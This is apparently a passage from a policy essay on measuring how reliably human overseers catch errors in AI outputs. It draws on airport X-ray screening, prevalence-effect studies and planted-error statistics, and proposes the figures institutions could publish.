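Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment shows that human checks can help, but how much they helped depended on details such as whether people saw the assistant's verdict. Each institution therefore needs its own figures on the benefit of human checks, which favours Green's view of who should have to produce the evidence.

### Planted threats in airport X-rays

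For decades, airports have tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat sees a message that it was artificial, and one who lets it pass sees a message that they missed it. The employer gets a running record of how many planted threats each screener catches, and the screener gets immediate feedback during live work. Most screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback because real threats are so rare.

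EU aviation-security rules, unlike the AI Act, require proof of competence. Commission Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 requires X-ray equipment operators to have regular image-recognition training and testing and to renew their certification at least every three years.

Training on such images does improve detection. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five practice sessions. The participants became faster and more sensitive. Their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife once they were looking at it, but not at scanning the bags. Their performance fell when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives. In *Investigating Training, Transfer and Viewpoint Effects Resulting from Recurrent CBT of X-Ray Image Interpretation* (2008), Koller, Hardmeier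 and colleagues found that recurrent computer training also improved detection by working screeners, and that the benefit extended to new objects that looked similar to the trained ones.

Practice carried over to new threats that resembled old ones, but it helped less as the resemblance weakened. An institution that trains people to spot invented references and wrong dates in AI outputs should expect them to get better at catching those errors, and perhaps misquoted references, but not flawed statistical arguments.

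Covert tests can reveal weaknesses that planted images miss. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried fake explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The X-ray screeners weren't responsible for every failure. In one case, an officer patted down an investigator and missed a fake bomb taped to his back. High scores on planted images wouldn't have revealed that weakness, because the images test only X-ray screening.

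### People miss more when errors are rare

People are more likely to miss even a familiar threat when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

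*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) traced these errors mainly to a higher threshold for reporting a target. When targets were rare, people could still tell bags with targets from bags without, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This is reasonable in a sense, because the threshold that gives the highest accuracy rises as targets become rarer.

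Some of the misses may be mistaken keypresses. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people used to answering "no" often pressed the key before they could stop themselves, and caught the mistake when they could correct it. An "undo" button is an easy precaution, but *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) showed that it doesn't solve the problem for harder targets.

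Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in their 2007 experiments, and most failed. The one that worked was a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. Participants then kept a better threshold through a period with rare targets and no feedback.

*Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) repeated this with 125 new US screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners searched three blocks of simulated bags in which at most 5% contained a threat, then a block with feedback in which half the bags contained one, then another block with few threats. They caught more threats in the last block than in the first three. They had also practiced more by then, so the block with feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

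A burst that moves only the threshold also increases false alarms. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 2 who catches 50% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. Moving the threshold to the midpoint raises these figures to 84% and 16%. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, the judge will raise about 400 extra false alarms for each additional error caught. That may be acceptable if a false alarm takes two minutes to recheck and a miss lets a bomb onto an aircraft, but not if every alarm stops an AI agent for a day.

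The prevalence effect also makes ordinary tests misleading. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer, they missed 12%. A hospital relying on the second test would have expected fewer than half the misses that occurred in its clinic.

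All these experiments used images, and reading an AI system's legal advice is a different task. But readers may be affected too, since the search-result workers in Le and colleagues' experiment also changed their threshold according to how often each answer came up during practice.

### How many planted errors does a claim need?

Suppose a hospital wants to claim that an overseer misses fewer than 1% of an AI system's errors. It plants errors in the overseer's live work and finds that the overseer catches all of them. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* errors in a row is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out any miss rate that would make a perfect record less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies:

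$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if an overseer catches every planted error in a test, the 95% upper limit on their true miss rate is about three divided by the number of errors planted. After 30 planted errors without a miss, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. To support a claim of less than 1%, the hospital needs about 300 planted errors without a miss.

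A good overseer can easily fail such a strict test. Someone who misses only 0.5% of errors, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. The hospital can allow for a miss or two by planting more errors. To support the same claim, it needs 473 errors if it allows one miss and 628 if it allows two. It has to fix the number beforehand, because if it keeps testing until the result looks good, it will eventually get a good result by chance.

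Pooling overseers' results saves effort but supports a weaker claim. If ten overseers each catch 30 out of 30 errors, the hospital can say that the group's average miss rate is below 1%, but not that each person's is, because an overseer who misses 5% of errors still has a 21% chance of catching 30 in a row.

Collecting 300 results takes time. If one in 1,000 outputs is wrong, an overseer who reviews 200 a day will encounter about one real error in a five-day week. If the hospital plants four errors a day, the overseer gets 20 known errors a week and reaches 300 in 15 weeks. By then, the supplier may have replaced the AI system.

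The planted errors also raise the share of wrong outputs from 0.1% to about 2%, which probably makes the overseer more alert. That is a benefit of the method, but it means the measured miss rate applies only while the planting continues. If the hospital certifies its staff and then stops planting errors, the miss rate may rise without anyone noticing.

More seriously, the claim covers only errors like the planted ones. Suppose the overseer misses 1% of those but half of an unfamiliar kind that makes up a tenth of all real errors. The overall miss rate is then nearly 6%, but the hospital would still measure 1% in its test. It would do better to have a separate team invent errors that its overseers have never practised on and record how many the overseers miss the first time, though even this team can plant only errors that someone understands.

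### What an institution should publish

Anyone deciding how far to trust an institution's overseers needs to know which errors they catch, how well they judge unfamiliar work, whether they are right more often when they are more confident, and what happens to the cases they can't judge. An overall accuracy score doesn't show any of this. The table shows what a hypothetical bank might publish about staff who check an AI system's lending decisions.

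| | Salaried applicants | Self-employed applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on known-answer test | 376 of 400 (94%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Planted errors missed in live work | 2 of 300 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct decisions wrongly rejected | 3% | 4% |
| Verdicts given with 95% confidence that were right | 96% | 80% |
| Live cases set aside for a specialist | 4% | 5% |

The true miss rate is probably below about 2% for salaried applicants, but for the self-employed it could be anywhere from 11% to 47%. That range is wide because the bank has planted so few errors in that group. Adding the two columns would hide this difference. It would give seven misses out of 320, or about 2%, and the bank could truthfully advertise that its staff catch 98% of planted errors.

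The last two rows suggest why. The staff are overconfident about self-employed applicants and rarely pass them on, so they don't seem to know that they can't judge these cases reliably. The bank could send all such cases to specialists while it trains the other staff. It should also report the specialists' decisions, since passing a case on is safe only if somebody resolves it. The table includes a row on correct decisions because staff who reject everything would never miss an error.

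The bank should state what kinds of error it planted, how common they were in the live work, which version of the AI system it used, and how many people it dropped before calculating the results. It can withhold the items and describe the kinds of error only in general terms, so that staff can't learn to recognise the planted items. It doesn't need to name individuals, but it should give the range of individual results, because a good average can include someone who misses a third of the errors.

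This would cost far more than recording who attended a course. Small companies that couldn't afford 300 planted errors for every kind of case could pool results with other users of the same system or make a weaker claim. An institution that has planted only 30 errors in one kind of case can still honestly say that its overseers miss fewer than 10% of such errors. EU regulators could ask for these figures without a new law, for example in the impact-assessment template, on which the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027.
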